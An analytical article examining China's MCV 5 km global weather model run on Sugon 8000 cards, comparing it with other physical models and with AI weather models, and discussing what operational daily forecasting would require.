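SD3 is the fairest comparison for MCV because it very probably ran on the same cards. By the earlier estimate of SD3's fixed overhead, using patches the size of MCV's would lower SD3's score to about 0.0019, still nearly four times MCV's. At that rate, SD3 could compute a ten-day forecast at 5 km on 3,840 cards in about 15 minutes.

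SD3's lower precision could explain up to a factor of two of the gap, if MCV ran entirely in double precision. MCV's method also does more arithmetic per point, and TianJi rewrote its model for accelerators, while CMA added directives to existing code. Part of the gap may not be real, because "under an hour" is only an upper limit and MCV's time may include output, which the other three times exclude. If the calculation itself took 45 minutes, MCV's score would rise by a third.

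The score doesn't account for other differences either. ICON's chips have more than twice the memory speed of the Sugon cards, and its score leaves out the ocean and carbon cycle, which it also calculated. SCREAM's parameterisations run on a coarser grid than the one in the formula. With so many differences, a gap of 20% between two models isn't meaningful, but a gap of four or five times on the same cards probably is, so MCV could likely be made much faster.

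### Which "first" survives

Among non-hydrostatic models that national weather services have built for their own daily forecasts, MCV may be the first to compute ten days at 5 km in under an hour. SCREAM and CESM are climate models, ICON's record run was a climate benchmark, and SD3 belongs to a company. Even this narrower claim is uncertain, because weather services test new models for years and don't publish every timing.

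It is safer to call the run a first for CMA, whose ordinary processors need about 21 hours for the same forecast. If CMA becomes the first national service to issue 5 km global forecasts, it will have the finest operational global grid of any national service, and it will then be fair to compare that grid with ECMWF's 9 km grid.

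## AI weather models and their use alongside physical models

An AI weather model can compute a ten-day global forecast in a minute or two on a single chip, far faster than any physical model. AI models also often predict typhoon tracks with smaller errors because they are good at large-scale weather patterns, according to Wang Yaqiang, who heads an institute for AI applications at the Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences (人民網日本語版, 2026, *中国の気象AIが新たなスピードを実現*). The China Meteorological Administration already supplies such models to countries including Pakistan, Ethiopia and Jordan as part of a warning system that is much easier to adopt than a physical model.

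CMA still has reasons to run its physical model, which takes under an hour on 3,840 cards. AI models are trained on data that physical models helped produce, and most start their forecasts from atmospheric states that physical models helped estimate. AI models are also weaker at fine detail. Newer AI models are reducing each of these advantages of physical models, some more than others.

### How an AI model makes a forecast

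*High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* (Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) describes Bris, the Norwegian Meteorological Institute's AI weather model. Bris is a network with 229 million adjustable numbers, or weights. Its grid points are 2.5 km apart over the Nordic countries and 31 km apart elsewhere.

Bris was first trained on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that a forecasting centre makes by applying data assimilation to old observations. It covers the period from 1979 through 2021, with one global state every six hours. During training, the network receives two consecutive states and predicts the next one. The training program compares the prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

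The developers then trained Bris on chains of up to six predictions, because in a real forecast the network works from its own output and small errors can build up. Finally, they trained it on about five years of detailed Nordic data.

A forecast works as follows:

1. The program loads the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, at 1.3 million grid points.
2. The network converts these values to a coarser mesh of 284,000 points, with a long list of numbers describing the weather around each.
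3. In 16 rounds, each mesh point combines its numbers with those of the points connected to it.
4. The network converts the result back to the original grid, which gives 87 weather variables six hours later.
5. The program feeds this output back in as the new current state and repeats the process.

A three-day forecast takes 12 passes through the network, or about 30 seconds on one Nvidia H200 chip. At that rate, a ten-day forecast would take 40 passes and less than two minutes. Nordhagen and colleagues estimate from rated power that a three-day forecast uses about 5 watt-hours, compared with 2.3 kilowatt-hours for one forecast from the physical model that covers the same region.

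### Why 40 steps are enough

The Courant condition limits the time step of formulas that calculate each new value from its near neighbours. An AI weather model doesn't use such a formula. It has learned directly how weather patterns six hours apart are related, so it can cover ten days in 40 steps. MCV needs 96,000 steps, using the 9-second step estimated earlier. It also has about 24 million columns, compared with 540,000 for an AI model on a global 31 km grid. Together, these differences mean that MCV performs about 100,000 times as many column updates.

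Each update by the network takes much more arithmetic, however. Microsoft's Aurora does 47 trillion calculations to advance the forecast six hours, according to Hu and colleagues. On a 25 km grid with about a million points, that is nearly 50 million calculations per point. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such passes, or 1,880 trillion calculations, which one of the Sugon 8000's cards could do in four seconds at its peak FP16 speed. Real programs run slower than the peak, but networks come much closer to it than physical models do.

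Something like the Courant condition still applies, because a network must take in an area large enough to include whatever can reach a given point within one step. A thunderstorm can form and disappear within six hours, so a model that follows individual storms needs steps much shorter than that.

### The latest global models

ECMWF runs an AI model called AIFS alongside its physical one. Its ensemble version has a grid spacing of 31 km. Google's GenCast and FGN also produce ensembles. GenCast is a *diffusion* model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a weather map. This usually takes 10 to 100 rounds per forecast, according to Nordhagen and colleagues. FGN, which is newer, injects random numbers into the network and needs only one pass per step, as do AIFS and Bris.

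These ensemble models also avoid the blurring common in older AI forecasts. Suppose a place will get either 0 or 10 mm of rain, with equal probability. A forecast of 5 mm always has a squared error of 25, while picking 0 or 10 at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, or 50 on average. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict 5 mm, even though that amount never falls.

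Bris's training uses a different score, which compares several forecasts $x_i$ with the observed value $y$:

$$\text{average of } |x_i - y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } |x_i - x_j|$$

If every forecast is 5 mm, the first term is 5 and the second is zero. If the forecasts are 0 or 10 at random, the first term still averages 5, but the forecasts differ from one another by 5 on average, so the score falls from 5 to 2.5. Lower is better, so the network now learns to produce realistic amounts. This score alone left Bris's rain maps speckled because it treats each point separately. The developers added a second score for patterns of different sizes, which removed most of the speckle.

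China's newest AI ensemble, Fengqing, has a usable forecast length of 11 days, according to 观点新媒体's *风清AI气象预报系统V1.0投入运行 全球有效预报时效达11天* (2026). The announcement on 17 October also ranked it above ECMWF's AI ensemble overall. This is two days more than the national target for the 5 km physical model, but the comparison may not be fair. Ensemble scores often refer to the average of all the forecasts, and averaging raises the ACC, the score for forecast patterns. If each of $N$ forecasts has an ACC of $r$, any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, and their anomalies are equally strong, the average has an ACC of

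$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}}$$

With 50 forecasts and both $r$ and $\rho$ at 0.5, the average scores 0.70, which is above the usual threshold of 0.6 even though each forecast alone would be below it. 观点新媒体 gives neither the number of forecasts in Fengqing nor the score behind the 11 days, so it is hard to know how much of the lead comes from averaging.

### Training data and starting states

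The reanalysis used to train Bris depends on a physical model, because its data assimilation used short forecasts from ECMWF's model. An AI model trained on the reanalysis can be more accurate than that physical model, because observations repeatedly correct the reanalysis. But the AI model has trouble learning detail that the reanalysis lacks, including most of what happens between its grid points, which are 31 km apart.

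Most AI forecasts also start from a state that a physical model helped to estimate. Bris, for example, takes its starting state from ECMWF and the Nordic regional system, and would need another source if both stopped running their physical models.

CMA is trying to remove this dependence with Fengyuan, which makes global forecasts directly from observations. Sun (2025), in *China boosts AI forecasting for extreme weather events*, describes it as an end-to-end model that CMA released as an open platform in December 2025. If it works well, a daily forecast would no longer need a physical model for its starting state, though the training data might still come from one. The approach is promising, but neither Sun nor 人民網日本語版 gives any scores to show that Fengyuan can replace the physical model in this role.

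### Fine detail

AI models lose much of their computational advantage over physical models on a finer grid. Hu and colleagues built STRATA, which they describe as the first AI model to step the global atmosphere forward at kilometre scale. Its grid spacing is 4.9 km, close to MCV's, and it was trained on 17 days of output from SCREAM, the American physical model. Each step advances the forecast by ten minutes. Sound travels about 200 km in that time, so the network can predict tiles 576 km wide separately and then blend their overlapping edges. Training on tiles also turns a few days of global data into a very large number of examples.

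On 512 Nvidia H100 chips, STRATA simulates 741 days of weather per day of computing, so ten days would take about 19 minutes. Per chip, that is 23 times as fast as MCV. But STRATA has only 24 vertical levels, and if MCV has 91, as assumed earlier, adjusting for the difference reduces STRATA's advantage to a factor of about six. An H100 is also roughly twice as fast as a Sugon card in FP16, and adjusting for that reduces the advantage to about three. STRATA's small and medium networks need between 5,600 and 23,000 times as much arithmetic per simulated day as Aurora. STRATA's larger number of points and time steps accounts for a factor of about 900, and the rest comes from the extra work needed to predict storms at each point.

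STRATA also can't yet make a ten-day forecast. Its simulations stay stable for 24 hours and contain realistic storms, but large-scale errors grow over that time. This is unsurprising, since it was trained on only 17 days of data. More data may well help, but it would have to come from runs of a physical model, which take a lot of computing power.

Other developers start with a coarse AI forecast and add detail to it. *AirCast-SR* (Luitel, Singh and colleagues, 2026) refines forecasts from Google's GraphCast from about 28 km to 1 km over the United States. The network produces 67 hourly maps of seven near-surface variables in minutes on one chip. In most respects it doesn't yet match HRRR, the American physical model with 3 km spacing. In a winter storm in December 2022, its six-hour rain forecast had a correlation of 0.40 with the reference data, compared with 0.64 for HRRR. In summer storms,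 it did better than HRRR 18 hours ahead, with a correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.26. These figures come from single cases, and Luitel and colleagues trained the network on only one year of data.

Some of AirCast-SR's lower scores reflect the double penalty, because the realistic detail it produces may be slightly misplaced. More fundamentally, the added detail can't affect the original forecast. In a real typhoon, thunderstorms around the eye release heat that strengthens the whole storm and so changes the winds around it. MCV can represent at least part of this exchange on its 5 km grid.

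In November 2026, a Chinese team released One2N, a global weather model that forecasts in two-hour steps on a 0.07-degree grid, or just under 8 km at the equator. 冯 and 刘 (2026) report in *打破算力瓶颈！一块显卡实现全球7公里级气象精细化预报* that training took about four weeks on a single graphics card with 80 GB of memory. One2N saves memory by keeping a coarse 0.7-degree model unchanged and training only additional networks that correct and refine its output.

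In 120 ten-day tests, One2N scored about as well as the coarse model for the lower atmosphere, where weather occurs. For 84 tropical cyclones in 2023, its median track error seven days ahead was 339 km, compared with 1,025 km for Huawei's Pangu model. But Pangu dates from 2023, and track errors don't show whether the finer grid improves forecasts of rain or storm strength. 冯 and 刘 also don't name the data used to train One2N to produce its finest detail. One2N can produce forecasts on a fine global grid without a large computer, but these results don't show that its forecasts contain the same detail as a physical model's.

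| Model | Grid spacing | Step | Reported forecast or test | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCV | 5 km | about 9 seconds (estimate) | 10 days in under an hour | 3,840 cards |
| Bris | 2.5 km Nordic, 31 km elsewhere | 6 hours | 3 days in 30 seconds | 1 chip |
| STRATA | 4.9 km | 10 minutes | 1 day in about 2 minutes | 512 chips |
| One2N | under 8 km | 2 hours | 10 days, time unpublished | 1 card for training |
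| AirCast-SR | 1 km, regional | 1 hour | 67 hours in minutes | 1 chip |

Bris is the strongest evidence that AI can compete on a fine grid, at least regionally. Over a year, it beat the Nordic physical ensemble by an average of 13% for temperature and 10% for sea-level pressure at 254 Norwegian weather stations. The two were nearly equal for wind and rain. Bris has run four times a day since October 2025 for the institute's internal use.

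A single score isn't enough to compare these models. In the same tests, ECMWF's coarse AIFS predicted pressure better than either of the 2.5 km models, but both beat it for wind. Bris still predicts heavy rain too rarely, and its ensemble understates the uncertainty in its forecasts. When Storm Dave struck Norway in April 2026, Bris underestimated the peak wind, probably partly because the strongest winds came between two of its six-hourly steps.

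### A complete and consistent set of variables

A physical model calculates wind, temperature, pressure and moisture on every level at every time step. AI models usually provide less. Bris covers about a dozen heights, and AirCast-SR covers only conditions near the ground. That is enough for many public forecasts, but predicting the spread of smoke, for example, may require hourly winds at many heights.

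AI models can also produce physically impossible results. *最新!ECMWF机器学习天气预报模型AIFS Single重大升级* (气象学家, 2026) gives the examples of negative rainfall and more rain from convective storms than in total. ECMWF upgraded AIFS to include physical constraints and added variables such as cloud cover, sunlight at the ground and wind 100 metres up. Bris replaces negative rainfall with zero and keeps cloud cover between 0 and 100%.

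Such limits keep individual values physically possible but don't ensure that the whole forecast is consistent. If a network predicts 20 mm of rain, the limits don't require the air to have lost the same amount of water. The fluxes in MCV's core, by contrast, track mass as it moves from cell to cell. This consistency matters more to people who use the forecast as input for other models than to someone who only wants tomorrow's temperature.

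### Neural networks inside a physical model

Physical models can also use AI for the parts whose equations are slow to solve or uncertain. Radiation is a good candidate, because it takes a lot of computing and each column of air is calculated separately. A neural network receives the temperature, humidity and clouds in a column and predicts how quickly radiation warms or cools each layer, while the rest of the model runs as usual.

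*Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme and its performance in operational reforecast* (2026) describes a network that copies the radiation scheme in CMA's current global system. In two months of ten-day reforecasts with that system, the network was about as accurate as the original scheme and roughly eight times as fast. If radiation took 20% of the running time, the whole forecast would run about 1.2 times as fast.

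Stability is harder to achieve than speed. A small error in the network's heating rates changes the temperature, so the network's next input differs slightly from its training data. Over ten days, the inputs may drift outside the range of that data. The developers added physical limits on the network's output and used *experience replay*, which broadens the training data to keep the combined model stable.

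A network that copies an existing formula can't be expected to correct that formula's mistakes. A network can instead learn from a finer model. *Global climate modeling with improved precipitation characteristics by learning physics* (2026) does this with GRIST, the other Chinese physical model, using 80 days of simulation at 5 km. The network can then give a coarser model the average effect of storms that only the finer one represents. The method still depends on a good fine-scale physical model.

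### Help with the starting state

AI can also help a forecasting system make better use of observations. Satellites measure radiation rather than soil moisture or air temperature, so the assimilation program has to calculate the radiation the satellite would measure if the model's current state were correct. This is difficult over land, where soil and vegetation affect the signal. *Development and preliminary evaluation of a land surface brightness temperature assimilation operator* (Li, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a small neural network that does this calculation for a Chinese microwave satellite.

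Another use is to choose the different starting states for an ensemble. Random changes are inefficient, because most fade or hardly affect the weather of interest. A team that included a researcher from CMA's modelling centre instead looked for the changes that would grow most:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \;\lVert M(x_0+\delta) - M(x_0)\rVert$$

Here $x_0$ is the best estimate of the starting state, $\delta$ is a change to it no larger than $\varepsilon$, and $M$ is the forecast. Finding the maximum requires many forecasts, which takes a lot of computing with a physical model but is practical with the AI model used here, FuXi. The search then repeats for further changes independent of those already found.

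*“AI+物理”破解台风预报“黑箱”* (许, 2026) reports tests on 62 typhoons of a system that uses the AI model FuXi. With 31 forecasts, the system matched ECMWF's 51-forecast physical ensemble at 24 hours and reduced the track error by up to 32% at 120 hours. The most sensitive areas were the storm's core, its spiral rain bands and the region where it meets the subtropical high. Some of the improvement may come from FuXi itself, since AI models already tend to predict tracks well.

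### Steering SD3 with AI forecasts

SD3 combines AI's strength in large-scale patterns with the detail of a physical model. TianJi first makes a set of global physical forecasts at 12 km and collects forecasts from AI models. A machine-learning program gives each forecast a weight and combines them into a target for the large-scale weather. During the final forecast, SD3 solves its equations as usual but also moves gradually towards the target, a method called *nudging*:

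$$\frac{dX}{dt} = F(X) + \frac{X_{\text{target}} - X}{\tau}$$

$X$ is the large-scale part of a variable such as wind, $F$ is the change that the physical model calculates, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the model is nudged toward the target. For example, if the target wind were 6 metres per second stronger than SD3's and $\tau$ were six hours, the gap would shrink to about 2.2 metres per second in six hours, assuming no other changes. Nudging only the large-scale patterns lets the model develop its own storms and rain bands. The combined target contains little fine detail, so nudging everything would blur these features.

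Liang and colleagues tested the result on 730 forecasts, two per day from March 2025 to February 2026. The average ACC for the 500-hectopascal height in the northern hemisphere was still above 0.6 on day ten, and it was higher than that of the ECMWF and American physical models at every forecast length.

This is strong evidence for the combination, but not for SD3's physical core on its own. The target is a weighted average of many forecasts, some of them from AI, so it benefits from the averaging effect described above. The test also used SD3's 12 km version, and the ACC is a poor measure of finer detail. A comparison with an unsteered SD3 would show how much the steering contributes.

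CMA could try the same method with MCV using a moderate amount of computing. By the cube rule, about 14 forecasts at 12 km need as much computing as one at 5 km, and AI forecasts would add very little to that. Bu told Zheng that combining AI's large-scale skill with the detail of physical models is an important next direction, which suggests MCV doesn't yet do this.

### Whether MCV used AI in September

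郑 writes that MCV uses AI within its physical simulation, whereas GRAPES used it only to help with assimilation, parameterisations and processing results. This contrast is puzzling because parameterisations are already part of a physical simulation, and the article doesn't name the AI component in MCV. It could plausibly be a neural network for radiation, since CMA has tested one with its current model, but there is no direct evidence that MCV has one.

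Accounts of the September run, however, suggest that it used a physical model without a neural network. 三北 mentions no neural network among the parts that the engineers moved to the cards, and it describes research combining physics and data as something the machine will make possible. 赵 calls MCV a physical model, and CMA's staff described it to 陶 as a program that solves equations based on physical laws. 河南日报 mentions a "physical model plus AI assistance" approach as a lesson for other industries, not as a description of the run.

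The checks are another reason to doubt that MCV used AI in September. If the results from ordinary processors and accelerator cards matched bit for bit, any neural network had to give identical results on both. That is possible but would have taken extra work, which none of the accounts mentions. MCV therefore probably ran without AI, and 郑 may have been describing a development version or CMA's plans.

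### Simulation and AI on one machine

The clearest benefit of running both physical and AI models on the Sugon 8000 is that MCV can produce training data for AI. Sugon (中科曙光) describes, in general terms, a cycle in which simulations generate data and AI finds patterns that help improve the models. The machine's platform also supports a CMA programme that compares AI weather models and helps move the best ones into operational use.

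MCV can produce such training data fairly quickly, since each ten-day forecast takes less than an hour on 3,840 cards. Two forecasts would cover more than the 17 days used to train STRATA, and eight would match the 80 days used to train the GRIST network. A network trained on MCV's forecasts would also learn the model's errors, so CMA would first need to know how well MCV represents storms and rain.

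Saving a forecast as training data could take longer than computing it. Training a model with ten-minute steps like STRATA's would require 1,440 snapshots from each ten-day MCV forecast. At 200 GB and ten seconds each, they would fill 288 TB and take four hours to write. Keeping only 24 of an assumed 91 levels would reduce this to about 76 TB and just over an hour.

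## What separates the test run from a daily forecast

CMA and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, jointly issued a meteorological plan for 2026 to 2030, as 钛媒体 (2026) reports in *《全国气象发展“十五五”规划》印发*. According to an article with the same title by 高 (2026), the plan has 24 major tasks and eight core indicators, and its main projects include numerical prediction.

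The articles about the Zhengzhou run quote the plan's figures for weather models. 赵 gives grid spacings of 5 km for the globe, 1 km for regional forecasts and 500 m for key areas. 证券时报 also gives nine days of usable global forecasts and a 25 km grid for climate.

The run directly concerns only the computing side of the 5 km target, but it also gives a rough idea of what the other grids would need. The table assumes that each card handles 6,250 columns, as in the 5 km run, and that the time step shrinks with the grid spacing. The areas and forecast lengths are illustrative.

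| Target | Example | Cards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km, global | 10 days | 3,840 | 1 hour |
| 1 km, regional | 3 days, 5,000 by 4,000 km | 3,200 | 1.5 hours |
| 500 m, key area | 1 day, 500 by 500 km | 160 | 1 hour |
| 25 km, climate | 1 year, global | about 150 | 7 hours |

All of these targets are within reach of a machine with 100,000 cards. 郑 reports that GRAPES already runs regionally at the 1 km target spacing and that MCV is aiming for 200 to 500 m. The nine-day target is harder to reach by adding computing power, because it depends heavily on the forecast's starting state.

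陶, writing four weeks after the announcement, gives no date for daily use, and neither does 河南日报.

### A starting state for MCV

A daily forecast needs its own data assimilation system, and MCV's was still under development less than a year before the run. The programme of a national workshop, *2025年全国数值预报技术交流研讨会论文名单* (2025), lists a talk by Wang Jincheng of CMA's modelling centre on the system's design and progress. Another talk and a poster covered parts of a four-dimensional variational system, which searches for the best-fitting starting state.

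The talk, by Liu Yongzhu, was about MCV's *tangent-linear* and *adjoint* models. The tangent-linear model calculates how a small change in the starting state would change the forecast. The adjoint works backwards, from a mismatch with an observation to the starting values that could have caused it. For a single starting value and a single observation, the search minimises

$$J(\delta) = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma_b^2} + \frac{(d - m\delta)^2}{2\sigma_o^2}$$

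$\delta$ is the change to the starting value, $d$ is the mismatch, and $m$ is the sensitivity of the forecast to that change. The typical errors of the first guess and the observation are $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$. For example, a thermometer might read 1 °C above the forecast, and warming the air upstream by 1 °C might warm the forecast at the thermometer by 0.5 °C. If both typical errors are 1 °C, the best change is to warm the upstream air by 0.4 °C.

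A 5 km grid with 91 levels and five main variables has about 11 billion starting values. Without an adjoint, the program would need a separate forecast to find each value's effect. A single adjoint run gives the sensitivities to all of them. CMA can't reuse the GRAPES adjoint unchanged, because an adjoint has to follow the formulas of its own model.

The search also takes a lot of computing. If it needs 50 rounds, each taking as much computing as three six-hour forecasts, it would take 225 minutes at 5 km at the speed of the Zhengzhou run, nearly four times as long as the forecast itself. Weather centres therefore usually do most of the search on a coarser grid. At 20 km it would need a sixty-fourth of the work, or about 74 minutes on the ordinary processors that take 21 hours for the 5 km forecast. So CMA might not have to move the assimilation to accelerator cards straight away, though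 74 minutes is still a long wait.

In the meantime, CMA could start MCV from the analysis it already makes for CMA-GFS, interpolated to the finer grid. The large-scale weather would be about as good as it is now. But the starting state would lack most of the detail between the coarser grid's points, and the model would need some hours to develop its own storms.

### Keeping to the schedule

At two forecasts a day, or 730 a year, even a 1% rate of late or failed runs would leave forecasters without a new 5 km forecast about seven times a year. Bu told 证券时报 that nothing can be allowed to go wrong during the flood season or major public events, because an interrupted run or a storage failure would affect forecasts and disaster warnings.

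Hardware failures alone could interrupt more than 1% of runs. If each card fails once in five years on average, an hour-long run on 3,840 cards has about an 8% chance of being interrupted, or about 60 interruptions a year at two runs a day. The usual remedy is to save the model's full state regularly and keep spare nodes ready. If MCV saved its state once per simulated day, a failure would set the run back by at most six minutes, plus the time to restart.

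Spare nodes don't help if the whole site loses power or its storage fails. CMA's ordinary processors are too slow to take over at 5 km, but they could run the same code at 12.5 km in about 80 minutes. The work on making both versions agree would help in that case, because the coarser forecast would come from a model forecasters know.

Access to the cards is a separate problem. According to Bu, weather takes up only a very small part of the Sugon 8000, and the rest serves work such as drug discovery, new materials and large AI models. If CMA permanently reserved 3,840 cards and ran two forecasts a day, the cards would be idle 22 hours a day unless CMA found other work for them. The operators could instead pause other users' jobs before each forecast. They would have to start well in advance, because saving the full memory of 3,840 cards would take about 20 minutes at the 200 GB per second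 that SD3 reached on this machine.

If the budget allows, the simplest solution looks to be for CMA to have its own machine, with 480 nodes and some spares. 陶 writes that Sugon already runs and maintains CMA's operational systems, so the arrangement would be familiar.

### Hundreds of petabytes

Bu told 陶 that CMA and Sugon had accumulated several hundred petabytes of weather data in their earlier work together, and compared this to 200,000 or 300,000 laptops with half a terabyte each. Those laptops would hold only 100 to 150 petabytes, so one of the figures is imprecise. 证券时报 reports that the Sugon 8000's storage can handle hundreds of petabytes by keeping frequently used data on fast devices and moving older data to slower ones.

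A 5 km forecast that saves 200 GB every six simulated hours produces 8 TB over ten days. Running two a day would add nearly 6 petabytes a year, which is manageable. Running an ensemble of 50 twice a day would add 292 petabytes a year, about as much as the existing archive, so CMA would have to discard most of the output soon after making the forecast products.

Moving the data could also cause delays. Sending 8 TB from Zhengzhou over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take almost 1.8 hours, longer than the forecast took to compute. CMA would need a much faster link or would have to produce the maps and the input for warnings on site and send only those.

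### Months alongside CMA-GFS

Before MCV can replace CMA-GFS, forecasters need to compare both models' forecasts of the same weather for months. A batch of past forecasts can establish the average score but is less good at finding rare failures, which damage forecasters' trust most. CMA-GFS has such failures too. At the 2025 workshop, Li Li of the modelling centre gave a talk on why its medium-range forecasts for East Asia sometimes become drastically worse.

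If 2% of a model's forecasts failed badly, a test of 60 forecasts would have a 30% chance of including no failures. A year of twice-daily forecasts would include about 15. It would also cover a full typhoon season and show how the system handles late or missing observations, which is difficult to test with past data.

The Sugon 8000 has ample computing power for a year-long trial of twice-daily 5 km forecasts, which would take 2.8 million card-hours, as much as the whole machine delivers in 28 hours. The trial would still last a year because it has to follow the weather as it happens. If the assimilation system is ready by about 2028, CMA probably has time for one such trial and a round of corrections to meet the plan's target by 2030.

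### Fifty forecasts instead of one

An ensemble of 50 forecasts at 5 km, with 3,840 cards each, would need 192,000 cards to finish together in an hour. That is nearly twice the machine. The alternatives are to run the members in turns, use fewer of them, or make them coarser:

| Ensemble | Cards at once | Time | Card-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 members at 5 km, together | 192,000 | 1 hour | 192,000 |
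| 50 members at 5 km, in two rounds | 96,000 | 2 hours | 192,000 |
| 10 members at 5 km, together | 38,400 | 1 hour | 38,400 |
| 50 members at 10 km, together | 48,000 | 30 minutes | 24,000 |
| 50 members at 12.5 km, in two rounds | 15,400 | 48 minutes | 12,300 |

The machine can run the members in two rounds, but this takes up almost all of it for four hours a day. CMA could instead start 25 members at midnight and 25 at noon, and always combine the latest two sets. Each set would take an hour, but half of the members would start from a state 12 hours older and be somewhat less accurate.

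Fewer members make the probabilities less reliable. If the true chance of strong wind is 30%, the estimate from 50 members has a typical random error of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for ten members. The difference matters most for rare events. A flood-producing storm with a 2% chance would appear in at least one member 64% of the time with 50 members, but only 18% of the time with ten.

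Coarser members give a first system the most benefit for the computing they use. At 12.5 km, the whole ensemble needs only 3.2 times as much computing as one 5 km forecast. The members would represent uncertainty in the large-scale weather well enough, while the single 5 km forecast would show how the rain might look in detail. The members would still underestimate the heaviest rain, so forecasters would have to correct the probabilities for it.

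AI ensembles such as Fengqing are another option because each member needs so little computing. CMA could also use one to decide which physical forecasts to run. If 50 AI forecasts of a typhoon fell into five groups with different tracks, running one MCV forecast for each group would need 19,200 cards in total.

A new model also changes how an ensemble behaves. Its members should differ from one another by about as much as their average differs from the real weather. *预报模式升级对CMA全球集合预报系统冬季预报的影响研究* tested CMA's current ensemble in winter 2024, using two 31-day experiments on the same grid that differed only in the version of CMA-GFS. The differences between members grew faster with the newer version. For most variables, this brought them closer to the error of the ensemble average, and forecasts of moderate and heavy rain in China improved somewhat. But the members' pressure patterns already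 differed too much early in the forecast, and the upgrade made that worse. MCV is a bigger change than a new version of the same model, so CMA should expect to retune the ensemble.

### The 3 km test

Accounts differ on whether the 3 km simulation is finished. 中科曙光 and 河南日报 report that the team completed it, and 陶 calls it the first global 3 km simulation with the model. 赵's wording could mean that the work was still under way. Jiang told 郑 that the cluster might run MCV globally at 3 km in the future. Perhaps the team had completed a short simulation and Jiang was talking about full forecasts. None of these accounts gives the speed, the number of cards or the number of simulated days.

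By the cube rule, a 3 km forecast needs about 4.6 times as much computing as one at 5 km. Finishing it in an hour would require about 17,800 cards with perfect scaling. In practice it would require more, because each card would have only about 3,750 columns and would spend a larger share of its time on communication. The hour and 40 minutes estimated earlier for about 10,700 cards is over the 85-minute benchmark but within Jiang's two-hour limit. Jiang expects future forecasts to use clusters of around 10,000 cards, which is close to the number in this estimate.

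A global 1 km forecast needs 125 times the work of one at 5 km, equivalent to 480,000 cards running for an hour. With patches of the present size, the Sugon 8000 could run it on 96,000 cards, but the run would take five hours because the model would need five times as many steps. Adding cards would shorten the run only a little, which is why Jiang told 证券时报 that finer grids need faster individual cards as well as more of them. Longer time steps would also help, and implicit time stepping for MCV, which Li Jianghao of the modelling centre discussed at the 2025 workshop, might eventually allow them.

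### Chips designed for weather

CMA plans to have chips designed specifically for MCV, according to Zheng. Bu said a few hundred of them might do work that now takes more than 2,000 cards, and that the system would also become more stable. The article gives no designer or completion date.

The Zhengzhou run used 3,840 cards, so it is unclear where Bu's "more than 2,000" comes from. It may be only a round example. Bu could also have had a limit of 85 minutes in mind instead of an hour, which would require about 2,700 cards.

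Replacing 2,700 cards with 300 would require each new chip to do the work of nine current cards. Memory speed limits MCV on the current cards, so faster arithmetic alone wouldn't be enough. Without better reuse of data, each chip would have to read about 16 terabytes per second, four times the memory speed of Nvidia's GH200. Storing all the data on the chips isn't realistic, because a hundred variables for the whole globe would take about 5.8 GB per chip in double precision, far more than the fast memory on a normal processor. The designers would have to combine faster external memory with circuits that perform many of MCV's operations on each value before sending it back.

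The claim about stability is easier to believe. If each card failed once every five years, 2,700 cards would have a failure about every 16 hours, and 300 would have one every six days.

Better software could provide much of the same gain sooner. SD3 gets nearly four times as much performance from each card as MCV does, after allowing for the size of the patches. If MCV matched it, about 700 of the existing cards could finish the 5 km forecast in 85 minutes. CMA would probably do better to try improving the software first, because a specialised chip works best with a settled algorithm, and MCV's developers are still working on its grid and vertical scheme.
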